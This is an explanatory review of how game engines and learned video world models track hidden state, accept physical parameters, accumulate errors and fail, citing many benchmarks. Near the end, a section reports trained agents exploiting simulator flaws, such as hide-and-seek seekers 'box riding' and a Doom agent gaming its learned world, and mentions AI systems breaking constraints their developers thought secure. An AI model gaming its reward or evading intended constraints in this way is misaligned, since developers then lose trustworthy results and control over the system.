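The text stated the hidden value, but the generators didn't show its consequence, so none of this was a failure of memory. Adding a sentence that stated the required ending raised MiniMax-H3's score from 32 to 64 per cent of pairs, so working out the consequence accounts for a good part of the shortfall and showing it on screen for much of the rest. The same network reached 92 per cent inside the paper's Stateful Harness, a program that applies the rule in ordinary code. Even with the required ending stated, the forbidden ending often appeared somewhere in the clip as well. Under a stricter score that rules this out, MiniMax-H3 succeeded on 4 per cent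 of pairs and Wan2.2, the best generator, on 26 per cent.

Generators can also predict the wrong outcome when the fact that decides it is visible. In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) made small changes to a starting picture, such as moving a box from a few millimetres inside a table's edge to a few millimetres past it. They tested 11 generators on 1,680 starting frames from 25 simulated and real tasks. The predicted outcome flipped as often after changes that should not have affected it as after changes that should have reversed it. Better memory alone would therefore not be enough, because the network also has to base its prediction on the right fact.

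### Records of the past and estimates of the present

Developers have tried several ways to give generators a longer memory. Li, Meng and colleagues divide these methods into those that store what the generator has already shown and those that estimate the current state of the world. The distinction matters whenever something changes while the player isn't looking.

The simplest memory is a longer list of past frames, usually with stronger compression for older ones. The list takes more computing resources as play goes on, and the network may fail to use what is stored. *WorldTrace* (2026) found that generators could not reliably retrieve stored content once a session ran well beyond the lengths used in training. The paper's remedy is to give each stored summary a position label of a kind used in training. This improved recall of earlier views by 32.6 per cent compared with a sliding window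 of the same size, without retraining the generator.

A second method retrieves old frames by place. The software stores the camera's position and direction with each frame, and when the player returns, it fetches the frames that best match the current view. This works well for a room where nothing changes. But if an in-game skill has demolished a building, the software may fetch frames that show it intact, as Li, Meng and colleagues warn. Storing the time of each frame helps if a later frame shows the ruins, but no frame will show them if the building burned down while the player was elsewhere.

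*WRBench*, which tests events that happen off screen, found the same limit in practice. According to *Benchmarking whether video world models remember off-screen change*, giving a generator more of the scene it had already shown mostly helped it reproduce the old view and did little to help it get the hidden outcome right. Across the systems tested, consistency while a scene was in view was only loosely related to consistency when the camera returned to it, so a steady picture is a poor guide to what the player will find on turning around. Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, test natural processes such as pouring water and melting ice. They turn the camera away or block the view, then check whether the process has continued, the result is physically plausible and the scene is still coherent. They also found that current generators struggle to separate what happens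 from what is visible.

*World Observer* (2026) objects that several of these tests let a vision-language model judge whether an object's return looks natural. A ball may look natural in a place it could not have rolled to. The paper's remedy is to generate a panoramic video alongside the player's view, so that nothing is ever completely out of sight.

The third kind of memory is a recurrent summary, a fixed set of numbers h that the network revises at every step from its old value, the latest frame o and the action a:

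h' = u(h, o, a)

*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) calls such models stateful and contrasts them with large video generators that keep no explicit recurrent state. The summary takes the same memory and computation after an hour as after a minute. In principle it can track changes that happen off screen, since u could shorten a candle nobody is watching, but whether it does depends on training. If the network is trained only to predict pictures, facts that rarely affect the picture have little influence on h. Li, Meng and colleagues give the example of a blow that kills or wounds depending on the target's remaining health, and consider learned summaries unreliable in such cases.

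The fourth approach keeps a three-dimensional model of the surroundings and updates it at every step. *Beyond Pixel Histories* (Garcin, Walker and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, PERSIST, for worlds made of blocks. Its state is a cube of 48 × 48 × 48 blocks centred on the player, plus the camera's position and direction. At each step, one network generates the next version of the cube and a second predicts the camera. The system then uses ordinary geometry to calculate which blocks the camera can see and how far away they are, and a third network generates the image using the result as a guide.

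The cube includes the space behind the player, which keeps changing even when the camera points elsewhere. In the paper's examples, a player who walks backwards bumps into an unseen tree, and water that has been spreading off screen flows into view. Garcin and colleagues say that off-screen events sometimes have such visible effects, but they don't report how often these turn out correctly. They trained PERSIST on the same recordings as two other systems, Oasis, which uses a sliding window, and WorldMem, which retrieves frames by place. In a study with 28 participants, PERSIST scored 2.5 out of 5 for three-dimensional consistency, against 1.9 for Oasis and 1.7 for WorldMem.

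To do this, PERSIST needs training data that ordinary video lacks. It learned from 460 hours of play for which the game supplied the true blocks around the player. The version tested was too slow for live play. The cube is also finite, so a house drops out of the stored state once the player has walked far enough away. And because the cube holds terrain, it still has no place for a key in the player's bag.

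### A ball in a closed box

An object inside a container is a similar case to the key. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) examines what video networks retain of such an object, mainly in V-JEPA 2, which fills in missing parts of a video as abstract features rather than pixels. Its encoder turns the visible parts into features, and its predictor infers the features of the rest. The researchers hid a ball and compared the predictor's output for the hidden region with the encoder's features for two complete videos, identical except that the ball was still there in one and gone in the other.

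At the moment a moving ball was hidden, the middle-sized version of the network gave an output closer to "still there" in 92 per cent of scenes. About a quarter of a second later, the figure was zero. The network did better with a ball that had stopped before it was hidden, retaining it in 41 per cent of scenes on average. Copying the last visible features would have scored 97 or 98 per cent. When a box closed over the ball and carried it along, the network didn't retain it at all. Cosmos, a network that predicts compressed pieces of video one after another, kept a stationary hidden ball for more than two seconds but also lost one in a moving box.

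The encoder's features revealed a closed box's contents for the full 3.5 seconds of the test. Yet half a second after the box closed, the predictor's output contained the ball in only 2 per cent of scenes. Training the predictor for another 3,000 steps on artificial videos of balls in boxes raised its accuracy on that task from 5 to 100 per cent. So the failure is not built into this kind of network, and a little more training on the right examples can remove it. The network acquired a general expectation that things put into boxes stay there. Xie and Alanwar tested neither denoising generators nor systems with an explicit memory, so their figures don't directly apply to Genie 4 or PERSIST.

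A shell game is harder. Someone puts a ball under one of three identical cups and then swaps pairs of cups. Between swaps, every frame looks the same wherever the ball is. An engine stores the ball's position as 1, 2 or 3 and updates it when a swap involves that cup. A generator whose window no longer includes the start can do no better than a one-in-three guess, even if it tracks the recent swaps perfectly, because they reveal where the ball is now only if its earlier position is known.

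A network that stored every frame would keep the evidence but would still have to work through all the swaps in order. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026) makes this criticism of memories for long videos, which store what was seen instead of a state that depends on each swap. Shin, Hong, Park and Huang apply the shell game to video generators in *Can Video World Models Track Unobserved World States?* (2026). According to Zhang and colleagues, that work looks for the arrangement in the model's internal state over a chain of swaps, whereas WorldState-Bench states the hidden fact openly and checks the picture against it.

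### Several players in one world

When two players share a world, a generator has to keep it consistent across both views as well as over time. *MultiWorldBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in *Minecraft* with 495 cases. It compared the game's own engine with two multiplayer generators, Gamma-World and Solaris, and with a single-player version of Solaris. Averaged over ten abilities, the engine scored 91.69 out of 100, Gamma-World 21.39, Solaris 20.88 and the single-player version 10.06. Human viewers ranked the four in the same order. The table shows the tests most relevant to a shared, lasting state.

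| Test | Engine | Gamma-World | Solaris | Solaris, single-player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both views show the same added or removed block | 86.67 | 36.67 | 32.50 | 8.33 |
| The change is still there when the other player returns | 86.00 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Both views agree after the players place different blocks on one spot at once | 83.33 | 3.33 | 16.67 | 0.00 |
| A building is the same one after 3.5 seconds out of both views | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

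The engine's design guarantees that its blocks persist, so it probably lost points because the judging required a marker on the ground to be clearly visible in several pictures. Some of the generators' low scores aren't memory failures either. Xu and colleagues note that these systems often failed to place or destroy the block in the first place, which left no change to remember. The building test is clearer evidence, because the players only had to look, turn away and look again. None of the three systems kept the building in any of the 20 cases.

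When both players place a block on the same spot, an engine applies its rules to one stored cell and draws the result in both players' views. The single-player version of Solaris instead gave each view a block in that player's own colour. Generating the views together, as the multiplayer version does, can make them agree, but it takes more computation with each added player.

Several projects therefore put part of the state outside the pictures. In *MultiGen* (2026), each player has a separate generator, and all the generators read and write one external state. When one player kills another, the system removes the victim from that state, so the victim disappears from everyone's view. The system ran at about 20 frames per second with one graphics processor per player. In *WorldCast* (2026), each player's computer estimates that player's position from the generated video and the controls, then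 sends it to the other players' computers. In tests on the shooting game *Counter-Strike 2*, other players appeared where they should more than ten times as often as with joint generation. Since the positions come partly from the pictures, an error in one player's video can spread to everyone else.

In *MASS* (2026), one network first updates a shared state made of named variables, and another then draws each player's view from it, much as a game engine does. It ran a world with 1,024 players for 10,000 steps in the simple game *Snake*. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that a shared state prevents competing copies of the world, but all the players may still see the same wrong result because the network learned its update rule from examples.

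### Few systems let a program read their state

Even where a network maintains a state, a developer may have no way to read it. Wang and colleagues surveyed 200 works, 163 of which describe a working system. They checked those 163 papers for five kinds of output or interaction, including an interface through which a program can read the state of individual objects or physical parameters while the simulation runs. They found such an interface in 6 of the 163, or less than 4 per cent.

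The search behind this count ended on 30 June 2026, before *MASS* appeared, and left out systems that companies have announced without a paper, including Genie 2 and 3. Wang and colleagues also recorded unclear cases separately from confirmed absences, so not all of the remaining 157 papers are confirmed to lack such an interface. The gap is still large, partly perhaps because suitable data is in short supply. Li, Meng and colleagues argue that explicit states require recordings of play paired with the matching game variables, which are scarce. They collected more than 90 hours of such recordings from *Wukong*.

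Without such an interface, a tester can only check whether a generator has retained the key by walking the player to the chest, pressing the button and watching the lid. If the lid stays shut, the tester can't tell whether the system lost the key or failed to apply the rule.

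## Setting parameters, giving commands and changing one thing at a time

A program that can read a game's state can usually also write to it. A tester with that access can put the key straight into the bag, make it heavier, or weaken gravity for the whole room.

A command asks for an action, such as opening the chest, and the rules may refuse it. Setting a parameter changes a number that the rules use, such as the strength of gravity, the mass of a body or the friction between two surfaces. An intervention changes one thing and holds the rest fixed, so that any difference between two runs must come from the change. With θ for the parameters, the engine's update becomes

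s' = f(s, a, θ)

A command supplies a, and a parameter setting supplies θ. An intervention runs f twice from the same saved s, with one entry altered.

### Moon gravity in an engine

A cup falling from a shelf at height h = 2 metres takes √(2h/g) = 0.64 seconds to land when gravitational acceleration, g, is 9.8 metres per second squared. If a developer changes g to 1.6, roughly the Moon's value, and reloads the same saved game, the fall takes 1.58 seconds.

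The developer has edited one number, and the engine recalculates whatever depends on it. The cup now lands at 2.5 metres per second instead of 6.3, so it survives if the game's rule is that cups break when they land faster than 4 metres per second. Friction weakens too, because the floor pushes up less strongly on everything resting on it. A player who leaves the ground at 4 metres per second rises 5 metres instead of 0.8, perhaps over a wall the designer meant to be too high to jump. The chest stays locked and the cup keeps its colour, because no rule connects the lock or the colour to g.

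Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PhysEditWorld*, used this property of engines to build a dataset. They recorded play in 12 scenes in Unreal Engine 5 and replayed each recording with the same starting state, character, actions and camera rules, changing only gravity. They stored actions such as "jump" instead of raw keyboard and mouse signals, so that a player's mouse sensitivity could not affect the replay. They still had to check for replays that diverged for reasons other than gravity, and they discarded those. Because the actions are fixed, the replays don't show how a player would adapt to different gravity, for example by timing jumps differently on the Moon.

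### What a user can feed into a generator

A video generator has no variable in its code for gravitational acceleration, g. Users can control the generator only through conditioning, and the form of the conditioning limits what they can ask for.

A camera path is the most exact form of control. For each frame, the software supplies the camera's position and rotation or, in some systems, the line of sight through each part of the picture. A user can request a turn of exactly 30 degrees, but this controls only the view. Li, Meng and colleagues point out in their survey that players rarely think in exact paths.

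Some generators take key presses as input, much as a game does. Oasis, which generates *Minecraft* video, turns the keys and mouse movements for each frame into a list of numbers that the network reads. MineWorld, another *Minecraft* generator, inserts actions into the sequence of codes that represent the images. With either method, the same key may open a chest, pick up a torch or greet a guard, and the generator has to infer which from recent frames.

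Most video has no record of key presses, so some developers train networks to infer the actions. In a typical design, one network compresses the change between two successive frames into a very small code, called a latent action. A second network then predicts the later frame from the earlier one and the code. The code is too small to hold the whole picture, so it tends to capture what moved. The codes are unlabeled, so someone has to try each one to find out what it does, such as "turn left". A code may also mix the player's action with other changes, such as the wind blowing a door open.

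Text can express the widest range of requests. In GWM Worlds 2, each action is a sentence with a start and end time. It can be addressed to one character or the whole scene, and actions can overlap. In one of Runway's demonstrations, a player walks a survivor across a desert while a second user makes the campfire flare up and turns the sunset into a starry night. Runway's other examples include a dust storm and a room that floods with water.

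A game engine can flood a room only if a developer has built a model of water, rules for what floats and an animation for swimming. The user of a video generator just types a sentence. This is an advantage for the generator, because no designer can write a parameter for everything a player might think of. However, the generator produces only a picture of a flood, and stores no water level that another rule could use to put out a torch.

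### Quick responses and well-timed outcomes

Li, Meng and colleagues distinguish two delays in a game. Control latency is the time from an input to the first visible response, such as the camera starting to turn. It should be as short as possible because players notice the lag. Consequence latency is the time from an action to the outcome the rules attach to it, and should be accurate.

If a sword takes 0.4 seconds to reach a guard, the guard has time to step back or raise a shield. If the blow landed at once, the guard could not react, and the game would feel no more responsive. Falling objects need accurate timing for the same reason. A cup dropped on the Moon should land after 1.58 seconds, however fast the computer is.

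An engine handles the two delays separately. It starts the sword's animation in the next frame, then counts 24 steps of 1/60 second before checking for a hit. Generator developers have worked mainly on control latency, for example by training networks that need fewer denoising steps. A generator that produces frames in groups of 12 at 24 frames per second can still take half a second to respond, because a new key press has no effect until the next group.

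According to Li, Meng and colleagues, existing methods treat every delay as something to shorten and leave the timing of outcomes to whatever the network learned from video. That timing can be badly wrong, as in *Motion Without State*, where most of the generators tested stretched a ball's motion to fit the length of the clip. Runway's end times let a user choose when an action finishes, but the user then has to know when it should finish.

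### Properties that the picture doesn't show

A block that slides to a stop on a level floor slows at a rate of μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A video of a block slowing at 3.9 metres per second squared looks the same whether μ is 0.4 under normal gravity or 0.8 under half of it.

In *Physically Viable World Models*, Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) argue from this kind of ambiguity that a network trained to predict video does not necessarily learn the properties that determine what happens when someone acts. They accept that well-chosen experiments could reveal those properties. For example, a robot could pour a little of an unknown liquid and work out its viscosity from the flow. To test existing networks, they simulated scenes that look nearly the same but differ in density, friction, bounciness or viscosity. In one, a ball rolls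 down a ramp into a tower of either wooden or steel blocks.

Their argument is stronger than their evidence about video generators, which consists of two illustrated, unscored examples from one generator, LTX-2. In one, the text described a ball knocking over a cup of water, but neither the ball nor the cup moved correctly after contact. Neither example compares two values of a property, so they can't show whether LTX-2 would respond if a property changed.

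In *PhysicsLENS*, Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026) took starting frames from public robot videos and wrote two descriptions for each of 30 scenes. One fits the frame, while the other states a property that the frame can't show, such as tea as thick as molasses in an ordinary teapot. Four generators produced 119 usable clips from the second set of descriptions. Human raters judged 47 of these physically plausible, but 34 of the 47 didn't show the stated property. In clips from all four generators, the molasses-like tea poured as if it were thin.

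One generator, MAGI, produced 21 of those 34 clips. Its robot often barely moved, and a clip can't show how heavy an object is if the robot never touches it. Without MAGI, 13 of 26 plausible clips failed to show the property. A clip can also show the right outcome with the wrong physics. In Wan2.2's clip, an extremely heavy tape dispenser correctly stayed where it was, but the robot's hand passed through it. The study has only one clip for each description and generator, so the difference between any one pair of clips could be sampling noise.

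### Asking for an exact gravity

Raters may disagree about how thick molasses should look, but numerical settings leave less room for interpretation. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put values for gravity, friction and starting speed into the text for 100 simulated scenes and collected 4,000 clips from ten generators. To estimate the gravity in a clip, it reran the scene in a physics simulator with many gravity values and chose the one that best reproduced the clip's motion. It kept friction and the other settings at their true values, which removes the ambiguity in the sliding block example.

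The table shows the lowest error that any generator achieved for each quantity, and the error when the software analysed videos from the simulator itself.

| Quantity | Lowest error among ten generators | Error for simulator videos |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 73.5% | 3.6% |
| Friction | 68.7% | 1.4% |
| Starting speed | 53.5% | 1.1% |

Part of the generators' error comes from missing motion, because the scoring can count a clip with nothing to measure as 100 per cent wrong. The order of the results is better evidence of whether generators respond to the text. Clips with a higher requested gravity should show a higher measured gravity, but the rank correlation between the two was between −0.13 and 0.16 for the ten generators, where 0 means no relationship. It was 0.77 for the simulator videos. MiniMax-H3 had the lowest error for gravity, but one of its clips matched 11.8 metres per second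 squared when the text specified the Moon's gravity.

The team also tested 51 pairs of conditions on either side of a threshold. In one pair, a book slides towards a can at two speeds, and only the faster book tips the can onto a shelf. The larger version of Wan2.2 did best, getting both outcomes right in 42 per cent of the cases that the software could judge, but the text it was given also described the expected outcome. When the text gave only the conditions, no generator got more than 12 per cent right.

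### Editing one thing in an existing video

An existing video shows what should stay the same, so editing it is a more direct test of intervention. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PhyCoVE*, gave seven video editing models 533 tasks, such as making a yellow duck 5.5 times as heavy. For most tasks, they had simulated the scene twice, once as it was and once with the change. They then measured quantities such as the duck's final position, q, in all three videos. In its simplest form, the score is

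(q in the edited video − q in the original) / (q in the correct version − q in the original)

A score of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the model made the whole change. If the duck drifts 30 centimetres in the original and should drift 10 after the edit, but instead drifts 28, the score is 0.1.

The best model averaged 0.134 over all tasks. On tasks that changed a physical quantity, no model averaged more than 0.019. The models did better at removing objects, but they mostly erased the object from view without removing its physical effect. For example, when they deleted the float under a toy car, the car stayed on the surface. *VideoPhysEdit* (2026), an earlier system from the same team, rebuilds the scene in a simulator, makes the change there and generates the video from the result. It scored 0.481 on the ten tasks that suited it, while none of the seven models exceeded 0.145 on those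 tasks.

### Separate inputs for physical quantities

Some researchers give physical quantities their own input instead of putting them in the text prompt. In *Force Prompting*, Gillman, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) trained one generator to respond to wind and another to pokes. The wind generator receives a strength F between 0 and 1 and a direction φ, encoded as the three numbers 2F − 1, cos φ and sin φ. The sine and cosine ensure that nearly identical directions, such as 359 degrees and 1 degree, get nearly identical numbers. The poke generator receives a short animation of a blob that starts at the point of contact and travels further for a stronger poke.

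The training videos showed only flags, rolling balls and a swaying carnation, but the generators also learned to move many other objects. In comparisons with the original generator, which took only text, human judges preferred the new generators' response to the force 67 to 73 per cent of the time for pokes and 84 to 97 per cent for wind. They were almost evenly split on physical realism, so the new input improved control without making the motion more lifelike. The generators also learned something about mass, since the same poke could move a lighter object further. But the forces have no physical units, so a user can ask for a harder poke but not for one of 5 newtons.

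In a scene with several objects, each value must also be applied to the right object. If the text describes one of two balls as heavy, a generator may make both move as if they were heavy. In *Learning Explicit Physical Parameter Control and Benchmarking for Video Generation*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by outlining each object in the first frame and assigning it its own force, mass, friction and bounciness. Inside the network, each outlined region has access only to its own object's values, while gravity applies to the whole picture. The system handles only rigid bodies, and it treats every force as acting through the centre of mass, so a user can't spin a box by pushing its corner. In *PhyCo*, Narayanan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead supply maps of the physical properties of each part of the picture.

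Training on matched examples may also help a generator respond to numbers in text. Hu and colleagues trained the small version of Wan2.2 on their Unreal Engine replays, then tested it on a new scene at 0.25, 0.75 and 10 times normal gravity. They report that the share of pairs in which the higher gravity produced the stronger acceleration rose from 33.3 to 100 per cent. However, the accelerations they list for the untrained generator put two of the three pairs in the right order, which is 66.7 per cent by their definition. With only three settings, a random order would also be completely right one time in six. The trained generator's acceleration grew only 3.5-fold between the lowest and highest settings, while the requested gravity grew 40-fold.

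A simpler demonstration in *PhysEditWorld* starts with the player at the edge of a roof and the forward key held down. Two playable generators, Matrix-Game 3.0 and LingBot-World, kept the player near the edge and never showed a fall. After training on the replays, LingBot-World showed the player falling off the roof, and the fall was faster when the text specified stronger gravity.

### Two runs with the same luck

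If a user changes the gravity, runs the generator again and sees a ball land 20 centimetres further away, the difference could come from the new gravity or the new starting noise. *Look Back* (2026) says such runs differ by both action and luck.

One remedy is to average over many runs. Suppose the landing point varies with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres when the input stays the same. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of 14 centimetres. If the two runs use the same noise, and their landing points have a correlation of ρ as a result, the standard deviation of the difference is

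10 × √(2(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.9, this is 4.5 centimetres, and a tester needs only a tenth as many pairs of runs for the same precision.

In *Twin Rollouts*, Ma, Shi and Xu (2026) apply this idea to playable generators. They start from a video that the generator made, so the software can store the noise behind every frame. They then choose a moment, keep all the frames up to it, and generate a second ending with different actions but the same noise for each later frame. Each moment in the game must get the same noise in both versions. Game engines that use random numbers need similar care. If the changed action draws one extra random number, every later draw shifts, and a chest may open only because of that shift.

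If the player throws a torch to the left in one ending and to the right in the other, a painting that the torchlight never reaches should look the same in both. If both endings use the same noise and the painting still differs, chance can't explain the difference, so the network has wrongly made the painting depend on the throw. Ma, Shi and Xu also run both endings in a conventional simulator to determine which parts of the picture should change.

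The method therefore needs a world that already has a simulator. It also fails when the changed action turns the camera, because almost every pixel should then change, leaving nothing to compare. The only demonstration so far is in a small grid world, and tests on full video generators are still to come. Shared noise also does not make a response correct, since the cup could still fall equally fast on the Earth and on the Moon.

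Shared noise also can't settle every question about what would have happened. Suppose a game has two doors, and each player may try only one. A hidden coin toss decides whether it opens. In one version, heads opens both doors and tails opens neither. In another, heads opens only the left door and tails only the right. In recordings of either version, each door opens in half of the attempts, so a generator trained on the recordings can't distinguish the versions. But if a player opened the left door, trying the right one instead would have worked in the first version and failed in the second.

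*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves more generally that worlds that produce exactly the same recordings can differ in what would have happened after another action. In some cases the answer is clear, such as when a current carries a boat the same distance whatever its heading. For the doors, a generator with shared noise will still produce an answer, but that answer depends on how training happened to link the noise to the outcomes. In an engine, the tester can save the game with the coin toss included, reload it and try the other door.

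## How each kind of simulator fails, and which uses can tolerate it

Developers also look for bugs by reloading a saved game and changing one thing. Suppose a crate flies through a wall in a game engine, and a red mug in a generated video turns blue while it is out of view. A player may find the crate more jarring, but a developer can more easily repeat that error, notice it, trace it to a cause and fix it without changing other behaviour.

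### A crate through a wall and a mug that changes colour

| Question | Crate passes through a wall in an engine | Mug changes colour in a generated video |
|---|---|---|
| Can a developer repeat it? | Yes, from a saved state and recorded inputs, if the engine is deterministic | Yes, with the same seed, inputs and order of arithmetic |
| Can a program notice it? | Yes, by checking stored positions | Only by interpreting the picture |
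| Can a developer trace it? | Usually, to a setting or a line of code | Perhaps to a missing input, rarely to particular weights |
| Can a developer fix it alone? | Often, though later motion may change | Seldom, because training changes weights that all behaviour shares |

The two errors differ least in repeatability. A developer who controls the hardware can reproduce the mug's change of colour as reliably as the crate's flight.

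The failures differ much more in how easy they are to notice. A program can catch the crate's error by comparing its path at each step with the position of the wall. The mug has no stored colour to check, so a person or another network has to interpret the video. Some errors leave nothing odd to see. In a case from *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for robotic video generators, the instructions to Wan2.2 described a robot failing to lift a milk carton, as it had in the real recording. The generated robot lifted the carton cleanly, and the video had no visual flaw that would give someone who saw only the video a reason to doubt it.

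Automatic quality scores can be higher for the less accurate video. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared such scores with human ratings of how well generated robot trials matched real ones. Systems with steadier backgrounds tended to get lower human ratings (a correlation of −0.45). One reason is that a frozen picture has a perfectly steady background but does not change when the robot acts.

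An engine can also be wrong without any program detecting the error. With MuJoCo's softened contacts, a pen slowly slips through a firm grip while every stored value agrees with the engine's equations. Checking the state catches violations of those equations, but a developer has to compare the simulation with a real pen to find out that the equations are inaccurate.

A developer can trace the crate's error with one line of arithmetic, because the crate moved 1.67 metres in one step and the wall is 0.2 metres thick. For the mug, a developer can generate the video again with a longer context window, or with text that mentions the colour, and see whether the error disappears. This may reveal a missing input, but not which of several billion weights to change.

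To fix the crate, the developer turns on continuous collision detection for it. This has side effects, since the crate now bounces back and may knock over a lamp, but the developer can replay old recordings and list every difference. A generator's developer usually has to retrain the network on more examples, which may change anything it produces. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) measured such a side effect in learned simulators that overestimated the success of failing robot actions. Training on new failures reduced the overestimate by 12.4 percentage points, but it also lowered the estimates for actions that really succeed. Better predictions also did not reliably improve control of the robot.

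### How small errors grow during a rollout

Simulators also make small errors at every step, and each step starts from the result of the last. Let e_t be the distance between the simulated state and the true one after t steps. Suppose that the simulator's update is never wrong by more than ε in a single step, whatever state it starts from. Suppose also that the true update leaves two states that are a distance d apart at most L × d apart, where L measures the system's sensitivity. Then

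e_(t+1) ≤ L e_t + ε

because the existing error grows by at most a factor of L and the new step adds at most ε. If the simulation starts with no error, the limit is ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. After T steps, the sum gives

e_T ≤ ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1)

When L = 1, every term in the sum is 1, so the limit is Tε. The table applies the formula to a minute of video at 24 frames per second, or 1,440 steps.

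| L | A system it might describe | Limit on the error | Limit if ε is 0.01 millimetres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A marble settling at the bottom of a bowl | About 10ε | 0.1 millimetres |
| 1 | A box riding on a conveyor belt | 1,440ε | 14.4 millimetres |
| 1.01 | Balls that keep colliding on a billiard table | About 1.7 × 10⁸ε | 1.7 kilometres |

The balls can't leave the table, so an error limit of 1.7 kilometres doesn't narrow down where they are. The actual error may be far smaller, but the formula no longer rules out a completely wrong result.

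The same formula covers engines and learned simulators. In an engine, ε includes rounding, the effect of the time step and any wrong setting, such as too low a friction coefficient. Developers can often reduce the time-step error by using a shorter step. For a learned simulator, developers usually measure the average error on test recordings, but the formula requires the largest error over every state the rollout might reach. ε may also rise as errors take the rollout further from the training examples. Ma and colleagues saw signs of this in 40-second robot videos. Several general-purpose generators started plausibly, but then the viewpoint drifted and objects lost their identity.

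Even a perfect engine, with ε = 0, would soon differ from reality if the motion is chaotic, meaning small differences grow exponentially. An error in the starting state can grow by a factor of L^T, which is about 1.7 million for L = 1.01 and 1,440 steps. A ball placed one micrometre from its true position could be 1.7 metres out after a minute. No tester can set up a billiard table that precisely, so a mismatch with a single recording is weak evidence against either kind of simulator, and averages over many runs are a fairer test.

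The formula is also of little use when a tiny difference changes the outcome, as with the box near the table's edge in *The Flip Test*. L is enormous there, so a simulator can have a low average error and still get the fall wrong.

### Errors at the moments that decide the score

*Events, Not Pixels* (Liu and Tang, 2026) measured how much such moments matter in learned simulators of Atari games. A planning program can use a simulator to try out several series of actions and choose the one with the highest predicted return, which is the total points, usually with later points counting slightly less. Liu and Tang had the simulators continue real games for 60 steps, using recorded actions. A separate network, the detector, read points and game endings from each pair of neighbouring frames. Liu and Tang then replaced selected pairs of generated frames with the real ones to see how much closer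 the predicted return came to the true return.

Replacing the frames around events (steps where the player scored or the game ended) removed a median of 70 per cent of the error. Replacing the same number of pairs at random removed 17 per cent, and choosing those with the largest pixel error removed 15 per cent. The event frames typically had 0.85 times the pixel error of other frames, so they were not badly drawn. Replacing events worked better than replacing random pairs in 39 of the 44 combinations of simulator and game that passed the reliability checks.

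In the game *Freeway*, a simulator trained to minimise squared error showed 9 per cent of the scoring events at the right step. Accepting events up to eight steps away raised this only to 15 per cent, so most of the missing events never appeared, rather than appearing early or late. A denoising network trained on the same recordings showed 94 per cent at the right step. The same network did equally well on *Freeway* when trained to output a single best prediction, so its design probably matters more than its random sampling, which avoids averaging possible futures together.

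One exception was *Boxing*, where a simulator called DIAMOND predicted a return of 6.67 when the true value was 2.31. Based on the detector's output, most of the excess came from points at moments when nobody had scored. In most other cases, though, a tester who looked only at average picture quality would have missed the errors that matter most for choosing a plan. When Liu and Tang restored the real event frames in a planning test, the simulators ranked pairs of plans more accurately in all seven combinations that passed their checks.

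### Agents that exploit errors

Planning programs and learning agents also run into simulator errors more often, because they favour whatever earns a high predicted reward. This happens in engines too. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area so that the seekers couldn't use them to climb in. The researchers expected the contest to end there, but after 380 million games the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter.

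The trick works because an agent can propel itself even when it isn't standing on the ground. If it holds the box beneath its feet as it moves, the box moves with it. The contact solver worked correctly, and the fault was in the movement rule the researchers had written. An engine therefore guarantees the rule in the code, which may differ from the rule the designer intended. This problem is common. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including some in which the system broke constraints its developers had thought secure.

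Learned simulators give agents more errors to exploit than physics engines do. In their 2018 paper, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network's simulation of a *Doom* scenario in which monsters throw fireballs. The agent learned to move in a way that kept the simulated monsters from firing, which earned a high score in the simulation but did not work in the real game. The 2026 survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* warns that robot policies (programs that choose a robot's actions) may likewise exploit imaginary contacts, visual flaws or mistakes about when a task has ended.

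A developer could prevent box riding by letting an agent push itself only when its feet touch the ground. This would stop the trick from every position, although it might also prevent steering in mid-air. Ha and Schmidhuber made their learned world more random, so that the agent could rely less on any particular flaw. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead penalises parts of a generated trial that contain severe hallucinations, meaning events that the robot's actions would not really cause. Both methods make cheating less rewarding but don't rule it out, and the penalty can't help with hallucinations that the software fails to recognise.

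### The case for coverage over guarantees

Many researchers work on learned simulators despite these problems. Their case can be set out as an argument in five steps:

1. An engine's guarantees apply to its equations, which simplify the real world.
2. Some things, such as cloth, liquids and people, are hard to describe in equations that are both accurate and fast to compute.
3. A network can learn how these things behave from recordings.
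4. Many uses need results that are right on average, or in the right order, and can tolerate an occasional impossible event.
5. For those uses, a learned simulator that covers more of the world can therefore be worth more than an engine with firmer guarantees.

*Robotic Video World Models*, a survey by Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), argues that physics engines oversimplify, particularly for soft bodies, and take a lot of work to set up. To test a robot in a copy of a real kitchen in a physics engine, someone has to rebuild the room by hand and adjust its lighting and surface materials, whereas a video generator can start from a photograph.

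Engines simplify physics, so an engine can enforce its contact equations perfectly and still mispredict how a real object bounces, as Fazeli and colleagues found. Writing the equations can also be hard, though the difficulty varies. Engines can simulate cloth roughly, which may be enough for a flag in the background of a game but may not be enough for a robot that has to fold a shirt.

The evidence that networks can learn what engines leave out is weaker. Mei and colleagues themselves list hallucinations among the main problems, including objects that appear, vanish or deform in impossible ways. Cloth had the largest pixel error in Xue and colleagues' tests, though that is a rough measure. Networks handle people better in ordinary situations than in accidents, which the generators tested by Peddi and colleagues seldom predicted.

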